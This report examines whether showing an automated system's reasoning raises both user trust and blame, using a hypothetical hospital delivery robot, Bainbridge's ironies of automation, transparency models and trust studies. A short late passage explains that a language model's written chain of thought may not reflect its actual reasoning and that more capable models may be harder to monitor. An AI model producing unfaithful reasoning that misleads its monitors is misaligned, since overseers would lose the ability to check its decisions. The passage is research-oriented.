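# Automation transparency, trust and blame: whether showing a system's reasoning raises both

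## The claim and its terms

Automation transparency is the information an automated system gives, beyond its output, about what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Designers of robots, autopilots and decision aids often hear that they should provide more of it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft technical standard for transparency, cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle. One reason for providing it is a worry about people supervising machines they cannot follow, which goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Another is the expectation that people will trust a system more once they can see its reasoning.

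Showing a system's reasoning may raise users' trust in it, but it may also make the system look like an agent that acts intentionally, and people blame such agents when things go wrong. If both effects are real, the same display makes users more confident in the system when it works and harsher on it when it fails. Testing this hypothesis requires defining "trust", "intentional" and "blame" carefully, because each has more than one ordinary meaning.

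### A trolley at the wrong ward

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry drug trolleys from the pharmacy to the wards. One evening the pharmacy sends it to ward 4, but it leaves the trolley at ward 6, and a patient on ward 4 gets an antibiotic forty minutes late. The robot has a small screen, and the hospital could have bought any of three versions of the screen's software.

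| Display | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Status only | "Delivery complete: ward 6." |
| Mechanistic explanation | "Door sensor returned no signal; route table selected ward 6." |
| Reason explanation | "I believed the door was locked and wanted to avoid a delay." |

The sensors, the route and the error are the same in all three versions. The status display is the baseline and gives only the output. A mechanistic explanation cites parts, inputs, rules or causes, without mentioning beliefs or goals. A reason explanation cites beliefs, goals or intentions.

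Both explanations count as transparency under the usual definitions. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts the information an operator might need into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them, and level 3 covers predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Both explanatory screens are mainly level 2. A level 3 message might be a warning that ward 4 will probably get its drugs late. The journal version of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), treats the levels as independent, so a designer can show the reasoning without the forecast.

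Chen and colleagues drew partly on a framework for building software agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, so mental terms were part of the engineering from the start. A designer who follows the model in good faith could easily produce something like the third screen.

It is unclear whether the sentence on the third screen would be true. Philosophers call an account that cites the agent's own reasons a "reason explanation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, such a reason is a premise in the practical reasoning that leads to the act. It is far from obvious that anything in a delivery robot serves as such a premise. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current techniques for explaining machine-learning models do not reveal a model's reasons, though other philosophers have defended the view that they do.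 The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe counts only honest information as transparency, so this dispute affects whether the third screen would comply. It matters less to the hypothesis about trust and blame, which concerns how a nurse reacts to the sentence.

### Trust and reliance

Suppose that at the end of a week the nurse rates the robot's dependability 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire. That number is a trust rating. Her reliance is what she does when the robot next arrives, whether she accepts the trolley without checking it, checks the labels, or overrides the robot and sends it back.

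Trust in a system is different from reliance on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust but also on workload, self-confidence and time pressure. A nurse might rate a robot highly and still check every label on its trolley because the hospital's rules require it, or rate it poorly and skip the checks because she has eleven patients. Higher trust ratings in a study therefore don't show that people's behaviour changed.

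A high trust rating is not good in itself. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how often the system is right. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that is too high and "distrust" for trust that is too low, and they give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

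Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to single decisions. Accepting a correct output is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting a wrong output is misuse, and correctly overriding it is proper disuse. It is misuse if a nurse on ward 6 signs for the stray trolley, and proper disuse if she reads the label and sends it back.

Chen and colleagues expect trust in a transparent system to settle near the level that its performance warrants. They state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, which is awkward for anyone who recommends transparency as a way to win trust. A nurse who learns from the mechanistic screen that the robot picks another ward whenever a door sensor drops out should trust the robot less, and her lower rating would show that the display had worked.

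### Attributing intentionality

The nurse reads the third screen and tells a colleague, "It thought we were locked, so it tried next door." She is attributing intentionality to the robot, which means treating it as acting on beliefs, goals and intentions, whether or not it has any. Psychologists consider this part of a broader habit called mind attribution, which they divide into attributing agency (planning, self-control) and attributing experience (feeling). Intentionality falls under agency, so the nurse can think the robot had a plan without thinking it has feelings.

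In everyday speech "intentional" means "on purpose". Malle and Knobe's 1997 analysis of the everyday concept lists desire, belief, intention, awareness and skill as its components, and the third screen includes two of them in a single sentence. But someone can attribute intentionality to the robot without thinking it made its mistake on purpose. On the nurse's account, the robot went to ward 6 deliberately and delayed the antibiotic by accident. The difference matters because people judge deliberate and accidental harms on different grounds, as described in the Path Model of Blame, a psychological account of the steps from noticing a harm to blaming someone for it.

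Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about something or to stand for it. A belief about a door, a fear of it and a hope that it will open all have intentionality in this sense, and an intention is only one such state among many. A nurse could grant that the robot's stored map stands for the hospital corridors without supposing that the robot wants anything. The hypothesis about blame concerns whether people attribute beliefs and goals that drive action, so this report can set aside the philosophers' puzzles about representation.

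Attributing a mind to a machine is a fact about the observer and does not show that the machine has one. In the constructed case, the hospital can change the sentence on the screen, and the nurse may then change her view of the robot, even though everything that steers the robot stays the same. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, holds that artificial agents lack genuine mental states but that people readily attribute such states to them. One can leave the first claim open and still accept that the attribution does not show whether the machine has a mind.

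Describing a machine in mental terms may not show much about what the observer believes on reflection. Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, points out that people describe machines this way because it helps them predict what the machines will do, and that they are usually well aware they are dealing with an artefact. "It thought we were locked" may be a figure of speech, like "the printer wants paper".

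### Blame, cause and liability

Blame, in the sense the hypothesis needs, is a moral judgment against an agent for its part in a bad event. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish it from several related responses. The nurse can judge that a late antibiotic is a bad outcome, be furious about her evening without being furious at anyone, or call an act wrong without going on to blame whoever did it. Blame is aimed at an agent, and anyone who says that someone deserves blame is expected to be able to say why.

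People also use "blame" just to name a cause, without withholding forgiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a wrecked harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase.

The causal and moral uses of "blame" are hard to tell apart when people are blamed, and may be harder to tell apart when machines are. In *Causal Blame*, Chislenko describes a forensic expert who blames the brakes for a crash and a supervisor who blames the driver, and observes that self-reports of blame can often be read either way. If the nurse answers "5 out of 7" when a questionnaire asks how much she blames the robot, she may be holding the error against it, or she may mean only that it caused the error, as she might blame a flat tyre for a delay. The wording on the screen could affect which she means. "Door sensor returned no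 signal" encourages a causal answer, while "I believed the door was locked" encourages a moral one, so two groups could give different scores partly because they understood the question differently. Asking about cause separately helps, since it at least gives respondents another place to record a causal answer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) does this, with separate items for causality, blame and foreseeability.

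Liability is a legal question. Under current American tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or pay a victim (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). If the patient on ward 4 sues, the defendant will have to be a company or a human being, however strongly the nurse blames the robot. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" interchangeably with the fault that jurors assign, so their percentages measure something closer to a verdict than to resentment.

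### The argument

With the terms fixed, the hypothesis becomes a short argument:

1. Transparency raises trust.
2. Showing a system's reasoning leads people to attribute intentionality to it.
3. Attributed intentionality raises blame when the system errs.
4. So the same display raises both trust and blame.

Any of the three premises could be false, but the conclusion could also be false if all three were true, because they may hold for different kinds of display. "Transparency" covers both mechanistic and reason screens, though the premise about intentionality is plausible mainly for reason screens. Páez thinks that showing a robot's software architecture makes it harder to attribute a human-like mind to it, and he regards transparency and the attribution of mind as conflicting aims. Suppose mechanistic screens raise only trust and reason screens raise only blame. Each premise would then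 be true of some display, but no single display would raise both trust and blame.

A little arithmetic exposes another gap. Researchers usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, and they usually call 0.2 small. Let *a* be the effect of a display on attributed intentionality, *b* the effect of attributed intentionality on blame, and *c* the effect of the display on blame by every other route, all in standard deviations. In the simplest linear model,

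total effect on blame = *a* × *b* + *c*.

To use invented values, if the reason screen raises attributed intentionality by 0.5, and each further unit of attribution raises blame by 0.3, the route through intentionality adds only 0.15 to blame. An experiment would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold. The screen's direct effect on blame, *c*, may well be negative, because the nurse may find a robot that was trying to avoid a delay more forgivable than one that gives no explanation. If *c* is −0.2, the total effect is −0.05, so the screen slightly lowers blame even though the premises about intentionality and blame are both true.

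### What would count as showing it

To support the conclusion directly, a study must vary the display, measure both trust and blame, and include an error, since without one there is nothing to blame anyone for. Higher trust in one experiment and higher blame in another are weaker evidence, because the participants, the tasks and the wording of the displays will differ.

For the hospital robot, researchers would randomly assign nurses to one of the three screens and hold everything else fixed, including the ward, the delay and the harm to the patient. They would collect trust ratings before the misdelivery and blame ratings after it, and preferably trust ratings again afterward, since the error may erase any trust the display had built. Comparing the reason screen with the status display would test the conclusion as the argument states it. Comparing the reason screen with the mechanistic one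 would come closer to isolating the effect of the talk of beliefs and goals, provided the two screens conveyed the same facts. The screens in the constructed case do not fully isolate that effect, because only one mentions avoiding a delay and only one says "I".

The result would concern group averages, so average trust and average blame could both rise even if the nurses who trusted the robot most were the ones who blamed it least.

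The strong version of the conclusion is that trust and blame always rise together when a system shows its reasoning. One sound experiment in which trust rose and blame did not would refute it. The weak version is that they can rise together for some display, some task and some kind of error. A single convincing demonstration would establish this, but no number of null results could strictly rule it out, least of all null results from small studies looking for an effect of 0.15. A hospital choosing between screens needs an intermediate claim about how often, and by how much, blame rises with displays like the one it means to buy.

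## Bainbridge's irony and the case for showing a system's reasoning

Even if an explanatory screen does little to win a nurse's confidence, a hospital has a reason to want one. Someone must supervise the robot, and a supervisor who cannot follow its decisions has trouble telling good ones from bad. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control with some examples from the flight deck. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing it, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute that borrows her title.

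### The tasks left to the operator

Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". The expectation here is the designer's. Designers may regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also leaves that person the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the person who does them.

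These jobs are mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and both require skills that automation gives operators little chance to practise. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator moving a process to a new level by hand needs few actions and changes the output smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

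Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, and they acquire it only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She also notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, preparation that someone who has to step in suddenly does not get.

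Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

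Bainbridge argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more dimensions into account and using more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was inadequate for the job, the operator has no good standard for judging the results either. She concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

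The argument does not cover every automated decision. A nurse can check the delivery robot's destination by reading a label, but she could not check whether the robot had chosen the best order for forty deliveries across three lifts, at least not before the trolleys had to leave.

### Following the computer's decisions

Bainbridge makes the case for showing a system's reasoning in a short passage on possible remedies. If an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she writes, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that the operator can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot "trace back through the system's decision sequence" to find out how far the disagreement goes. She calls this ironic, since a plant that automates for efficiency must give up some efficiency so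 that a slower human can check the work.

Suppose the hospital can choose between two route programs. One applies three rules in order: go to the assigned ward, treat a door as locked if its sensor returns no signal, and divert to the nearest ward with an open door. The other, trained on a year of deliveries, scores every possible stop on several hundred inputs and delivers trolleys a minute sooner on average.

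When a trolley turns up at the wrong ward, a nurse can go through the three rules and reject the mistaken rule that a silent sensor means a locked door, though she may accept the other two. She then knows when to distrust the robot, and the hospital knows what to repair. With the learned program, she can see that the trolley is in the wrong place but cannot tell whether the same thing will happen tomorrow at ward 9. Using the rules adds a minute to each delivery, but it lets her find out.

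Bainbridge wants operators to be able to find where they disagree with the system, which a status display would not let them do. Her passage therefore supports showing the system's reasoning, though on narrower grounds than designers often give. Finding a disagreement may lower operators' trust, and she requires this ability only when they have to check decisions in detail. Elsewhere in the paper she recommends alarms, automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and systems that "fail obviously".

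Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on describing a system in terms of beliefs or goals. A nurse who reads "Door sensor returned no signal; route table selected ward 6" can trace the error to its origin. If she reads "I believed the door was locked" instead, she can see which step went wrong but not that the sensor returned no signal, so she has less information for tracing the error. The need to supervise machines therefore supports buying the mechanistic screen at least as strongly as the reason screen, while the hypothesis about blame mainly concerns the reason screen.

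### Responsibility without control

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators ran the process by hand at night unless managers were there. She takes this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Operators are responsible for an outcome that the computer largely determines, but skilled operators know that they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, she writes, the job is "very boring but very responsible" and offers no chance to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility requires.

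Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an accident that illustrates Bainbridge's irony. A Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it could correct no further, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea.

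Investigators faulted the captain for, among other things, failing to monitor the flight instruments properly. Strauch notes that the crew had been monitoring an automated system for hours, which Bainbridge thought people could not do effectively. The flight also illustrates her warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. The captain was responsible throughout, but during the critical minutes the autopilot was flying the aircraft, and its corrections hid how close it was to its limit.

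Bainbridge also argues that a person working with a computer must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same problems arise as in human teams with no clear allocation of responsibility. Showing the computer's reasoning can help, but only where the operator can act on it. If the nurse can read why the robot is heading for ward 6 but has no button to stop it, the explanation makes her more accountable without giving her more control.

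### A model with three levels

Chen and colleagues published their three-level model thirty-one years after Bainbridge's paper, and it gives designers a more detailed plan of what to display. They took its structure from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing environment. In Endsley's theory a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues apply the same division to what an operator needs to know about a machine. The robot's messages might look like this when it stops outside ward 4:

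| Level | Information | Message to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Destination changed from ward 4 to ward 6." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "No signal from ward 4 door sensor. No signal is treated as locked. Nearest open door: ward 6." |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | "Ward 4 drugs likely to be 30 to 50 minutes late." |

The nurse learns from the level 1 message that something has changed. Level 2 shows her the decision sequence that Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to follow. Level 3 helps her decide whether to interrupt her round. If she is in a hurry, levels 1 and 3 may be enough.

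Accidents described in Strauch's tribute show why operators might need the first two levels. In 2013 a Boeing 777 crashed on approach to San Francisco after its autothrottle had entered a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Only a small visual cue indicated the mode, and the pilots, who lacked level 1 information, did not notice that their speed was falling until it was too late.

On a cruise ship, by contrast, the officers could see that the automated navigation system was steering erratically, but they did not know why. They had entered the wrong sea state, then raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the turns worse. The second mate, who had not set up the system, took manual control and made them worse still. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. A level 2 explanation of how the settings were producing the turns might have helped. Neither case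 proves that a better display would have prevented the accident, because poor training also contributed on the ship, and Boeing had not told airlines that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed in this way.

Transparency also gives operators more to read, and Chen and colleagues expect it to increase workload unless designers present the information efficiently. They describe a proposed display for several uncrewed vehicles that draws a vehicle's icon larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target and varies the icon's opacity with the vehicle's suitability for the mission. An operator can then quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. They also cite a study of automated air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, in which a graphical display of uncertainty was more effective than a probability estimate accompanied by the logic behind it, which suggests that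 reasoning is not always the most useful thing to add.

In simulations of two systems with interfaces based on the model, Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that as the agents became more transparent, operators performed better and considered them more trustworthy.

Bainbridge asks engineers to constrain how the computer decides, whereas the model specifies what the interface tells the operator. A hospital could keep its learned route program, with its several hundred inputs, and add a level 2 message that summarises them in a line. The nurse could read the summary, but whether she could trace the decision would depend on how well the summary matched the calculation.

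### Whether the tension is an irony

The trust-and-blame hypothesis fits Bainbridge's definition of an irony poorly. If designers add explanations to raise trust, the direct opposite would be lower trust, not higher blame after an error. A nurse could blame a robot for a mistake and still rely on it the next day, in which case the extra blame would be an unwelcome side effect.

Bainbridge's irony fits better if designers expect an explanation to make responsibility clearer, and her remark about teams gives them some reason to expect that. Suppose the hospital's engineers wrote the rule about silent sensors, and the sentence "I believed the door was locked" leads the nurse to blame the robot for the error. The display would then have obscured the responsibility it was supposed to clarify. That would be an irony in Bainbridge's sense, though she did not make this argument. In her paper, she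 wrote about what operators can know and do, and made no claim about whether they blame machines.

Later writers have extended her idea. Strauch adds that automation can hide an operator's poor skills until conditions change, and that people can qualify to run a system without fully understanding it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to training, procedures and design. They define an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger and credit the definition to Bainbridge, although it is closer to a phrase in her abstract than to the definition she gives. By their definition, the trust-and-blame tension would be an irony only if the added blame worsened the problem that the explanation was meant to solve, for instance if nurses who blamed the robot stopped attending to its messages.

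Hollnagel and Dekker also describe a "forced anthropomorphism" in engineering. Engineers who study people and machines as a single system want one vocabulary for both, so if they keep some distinctly human terms for the user, they end up applying them to the machine too. This could put a sentence like "I believed the door was locked" on a hospital screen without anyone deciding that the robot should seem to have a mind.

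Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) comes closest to describing an irony of transparency. It proposes five new ironies. The first, that AI is still not that intelligent, has dated quickly, but two others become more serious as systems improve. The more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the less able people are to understand it. People also find it harder to judge whether to trust a system that communicates more naturally, because fluent language tends to remove cues such as the source of the information and conflicts in the data. The robot's reason screen has this defect on a small scale, since it presents a missing sensor reading as a belief.

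Endsley still recommends transparency, which she distinguishes from explanations that people study at leisure to learn how a system works. Someone making decisions in real time may not have time to study such explanations, so she favours displays that show what the system is doing and how well it is working at that moment.

Bainbridge herself suggested that operators may learn little about a process from a display that is too easy to use, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means. She accepted that displays matched to the operator's thinking support rapid reactions, but thought it would be ironic if the best-matched display turned out not to be the best one to provide.

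Experiments suggest that showing a system's reasoning can also make people worse at rejecting its bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students accepted or rejected advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The advice was right 75% of the time, and students used it more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning behind it. But in two earlier studies the paper describes, transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and it helped them more in accepting good advice than in rejecting bad advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparent advice rejected less of the bad advice. If the purpose of showing the reasoning is to help people catch errors, that result is an irony by either definition, without any assumption about blame.

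### Displayed and actual reasoning

A language model's displayed reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they respond. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether people can follow these steps from whether the steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's actual reasoning. If the steps are unfaithful, an operator could follow and agree with every one without having checked the reasoning behind the decision. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two imperfect proxies for how useful the steps are to a monitor, namely how well a model reasons without written steps and how much it can control the steps it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training reasoned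 better without written steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over the steps. The paper concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

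## Whether transparency raises trust

The first premise of the trust-and-blame argument is that transparency raises trust. Researchers usually test this by varying how much of a system's reasoning people see and then measuring their trust with a questionnaire. Trust ratings tend to rise, though not by much and not in every experiment. When researchers also record what people do, they sometimes find that people accept more of the system's advice, both right and wrong. People may trust a system more after reading its reasoning even when that reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

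### Pooled results

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them, though they give the figure as 0.194 elsewhere in the paper. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the text. It is weak by their own scale, which uses that label for correlations from 0.1 to 0.3.

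The correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.04). Converted to the *d* scale, it would be about 0.4, twice the size that researchers usually call small, if every study had compared equal groups of people with and without explanations. But some of the 90 studies concerned data governance or bias, and 30 assessed trust through interviews, observation and similar methods instead of questionnaires. If a study asks the same people to rate a system's explainability and their trust in it, the two ratings can also rise together just because those people like the system. The 0.4 is therefore only a rough guide to how adding an explanation affects trust.

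The results also varied from study to study, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies (heterogeneity) rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be between about 0 and 0.4. A hospital that adds an explanatory screen might see no change in nurses' trust, or a noticeable rise.

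Reviewers disagree about whether transparency also improves performance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a heavier workload. One of them is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) lists that meta-analysis as covering 81 studies and describes its statistical claims as partial.

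Rajabiyazdi limited her search to randomised experiments and found 46 that qualified. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that she pooled ten comparable ones and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies can easily miss a small effect, so transparency may still make a difference. She does say the result counts against treating it as a principle that works everywhere. Thirty-eight of the 46 experiments measured trust, but as of 2023 she had not yet pooled those results.

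Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had more data, with 27 articles on explainable AI ("XAI") and tasks in which people choose among fixed options. Comparing AI advice that came with an explanation to AI advice alone, across 7,706 participants, Haag found that explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. Even that may be too high, because the less rigorous studies reported larger gains:

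| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval just included zero. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the factors behind a prediction, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the result.

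People who received explained advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no AI help. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. Haag's analysis does not cover trust, but it gives a reason to be careful with any rise in trust that Atf and Lewis's correlation reflects, because explanations may make people more trusting without making them much more accurate.

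### Displays that raised trust ratings

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments in which participants chose an uncrewed vehicle with advice from software. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one. The sparse display showed how heavily the software weighted travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display added bar graphs of the software's calculations for each vehicle, with symbols for rain and other conditions it had taken into account.

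Students rated their trust higher after using the fuller display. Among those who saw only the advice and the display, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. The other students also saw a label showing whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, and their rise in trust was too small to be statistically significant. The label may have made the graphs less important to them, but the rise in trust did not differ reliably between the two groups.

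Two other experiments from the same university also found higher trust and more accurate decisions with greater transparency. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Participants with less time made worse decisions, and greater transparency did not reduce this effect. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants got a prompt to slow down and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate, but it did not improve their accuracy.

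Transparency has raised trust fairly consistently on this task, although one earlier experiment that used it found no increase. The participants in the 131-person experiment were novices with only one job to do, unlike a nurse caring for eleven patients.

Luo, Du and Yang measured how trust changed over time in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*. Their 28 participants hunted for gold on a small grid containing pits and a monster. An assistant recommended each move by marking a square with a star. In one of two conditions, it also showed a table of every available move, with the chance of each outcome and the expected score. Everyone played five maps in each condition and rated their trust after every map.

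Trust rose from map to map when players could see the table, ending at about 8 out of 9, but stayed roughly flat without it, ending at about 6.8. Players also accepted more recommendations with the table, though they accepted nearly all of them either way. Luo and colleagues report no effect on the players' scores, but the statistics printed for that result duplicate the ones for acceptance, so readers cannot check it.

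On average, the assistant scored 91% of what a player who knew the whole map could have achieved. Luo and colleagues therefore consider the higher trust better calibrated, which seems right for this assistant. Because the assistant was so good, the experiment cannot show whether the table would have helped people notice a bad one.

The displays in both laboratories were graphs, symbols and tables of probabilities, all mechanistic explanations. For displays of this kind, the experiments support the premise that transparency raises trust. They provide little evidence on whether an explanation that cites a belief, such as "I believed the door was locked", would raise trust.

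### Errors and expectations

The idea that an explanation can protect trust from errors goes back at least to *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). Students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated detector. At first they considered the detector trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The researchers told them that the detector responds to human-like shapes, which shading from a tree can sometimes form.

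*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), an early argument from the US Air Force's research office for making robots transparent, cites this result as evidence that such information helps people calibrate their trust. This reads too much into the result, because restoring trust improves calibration only if the detector deserves the trust, and Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation increased trust and reliance whether or not they were warranted. The remark about tree shadows gives a cause for the errors but not their frequency, so it would be equally true of a detector that is wrong on 5% of slides and one that is wrong on 45%.

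In one driving-simulator experiment, 47 people rode in a highly automated car. Beforehand, the researchers warned about half of them that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and put the car into an emergency mode, and let them experience this in a practice drive. The others heard only that an emergency mode existed. The warning did not measurably reduce trust at the start.

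Some people in each group then experienced a malfunction during the main drive. Among those without the warning, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then recovered to 5.55 by the next measurement. Among those with the warning, it fell from 5.75 to 5.67. By the end of the drive the two averages were almost identical, so at most the warning prevented a brief dip. Even this is uncertain, because the groups had 11 and 12 people and the researchers tested for a dip in each group separately. A significant dip in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differed.

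More information can also damage people's opinion of a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a meter that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was. Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience while watching it. Some saw only the overall reading. Others also saw each word coloured to show its score, which revealed nearly all of how the meter worked.

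The effect of the coloured words depended on how far the meter's reading was from the writer's own view of the text. If the two matched, people who saw the colours rated the meter about 1.4 points less accurate than people who did not. The difference shrank as the mismatch grew, and reversed once the mismatch exceeded about 1.3 points on the scale writers used to judge their text. Writers who had been content with the reading noticed mistakes in individual words. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the software had scored "thrilled" as very positive. Writers who had thought the reading was wrong could at least see that the meter worked in a sensible way.

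Springer and Whittaker mainly measured perceived accuracy, which is close to trust but not the same. Their result also casts some doubt on the idea that transparency improves calibration. Among people who saw only the overall reading, accuracy ratings followed the mismatch very closely (correlation −0.90). Among people who saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. The second group understood the meter better, but their ratings did not reflect how well it had read their writing.

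The effect of transparency on trust also depends on how reliable the system is. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, point out that earlier research typically confounded transparency with reliability, so a rise in trust might have come from better performance. They varied the two separately in a simulated coffee factory, where the automation was right either 65% or 95% of the time and operators saw either one line of system output or several. On the questionnaire items that described the system in positive terms, trust was lower when an unreliable system showed several lines. With only one line, poor reliability did not reduce trust, partly because errors were easy to correct and partly because operators could see little of the system's history.

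Transparency raised trust in Luo and colleagues' near-optimal assistant but lowered it in an unreliable coffee machine. The lower trust was well calibrated, but it counts against the premise that showing a system's reasoning raises trust. A designer who promises that transparency will raise trust is implicitly promising that the system is good.

Some experiments have found no effect. Rajabiyazdi asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with the help of a machine-learning model. The students saw a graph of the factors behind the model's prediction, a set of decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved trust, reliance, task performance or workload. An experiment with so few people, even if each of them sees every version, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.6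 standard deviations. The rise in trust on the vehicle task was about half that, so her result is compatible with the Australian ones.

### When higher trust makes decisions worse

Suppose a user has a decision aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Overriding its advice always leads to a good result when the advice is wrong and a bad result when it is right. Without explanations, she accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 93% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice, and her trust rating goes up.

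| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 74.4 |
| Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
| Good outcomes (of 100) | 80 | 77.4 |

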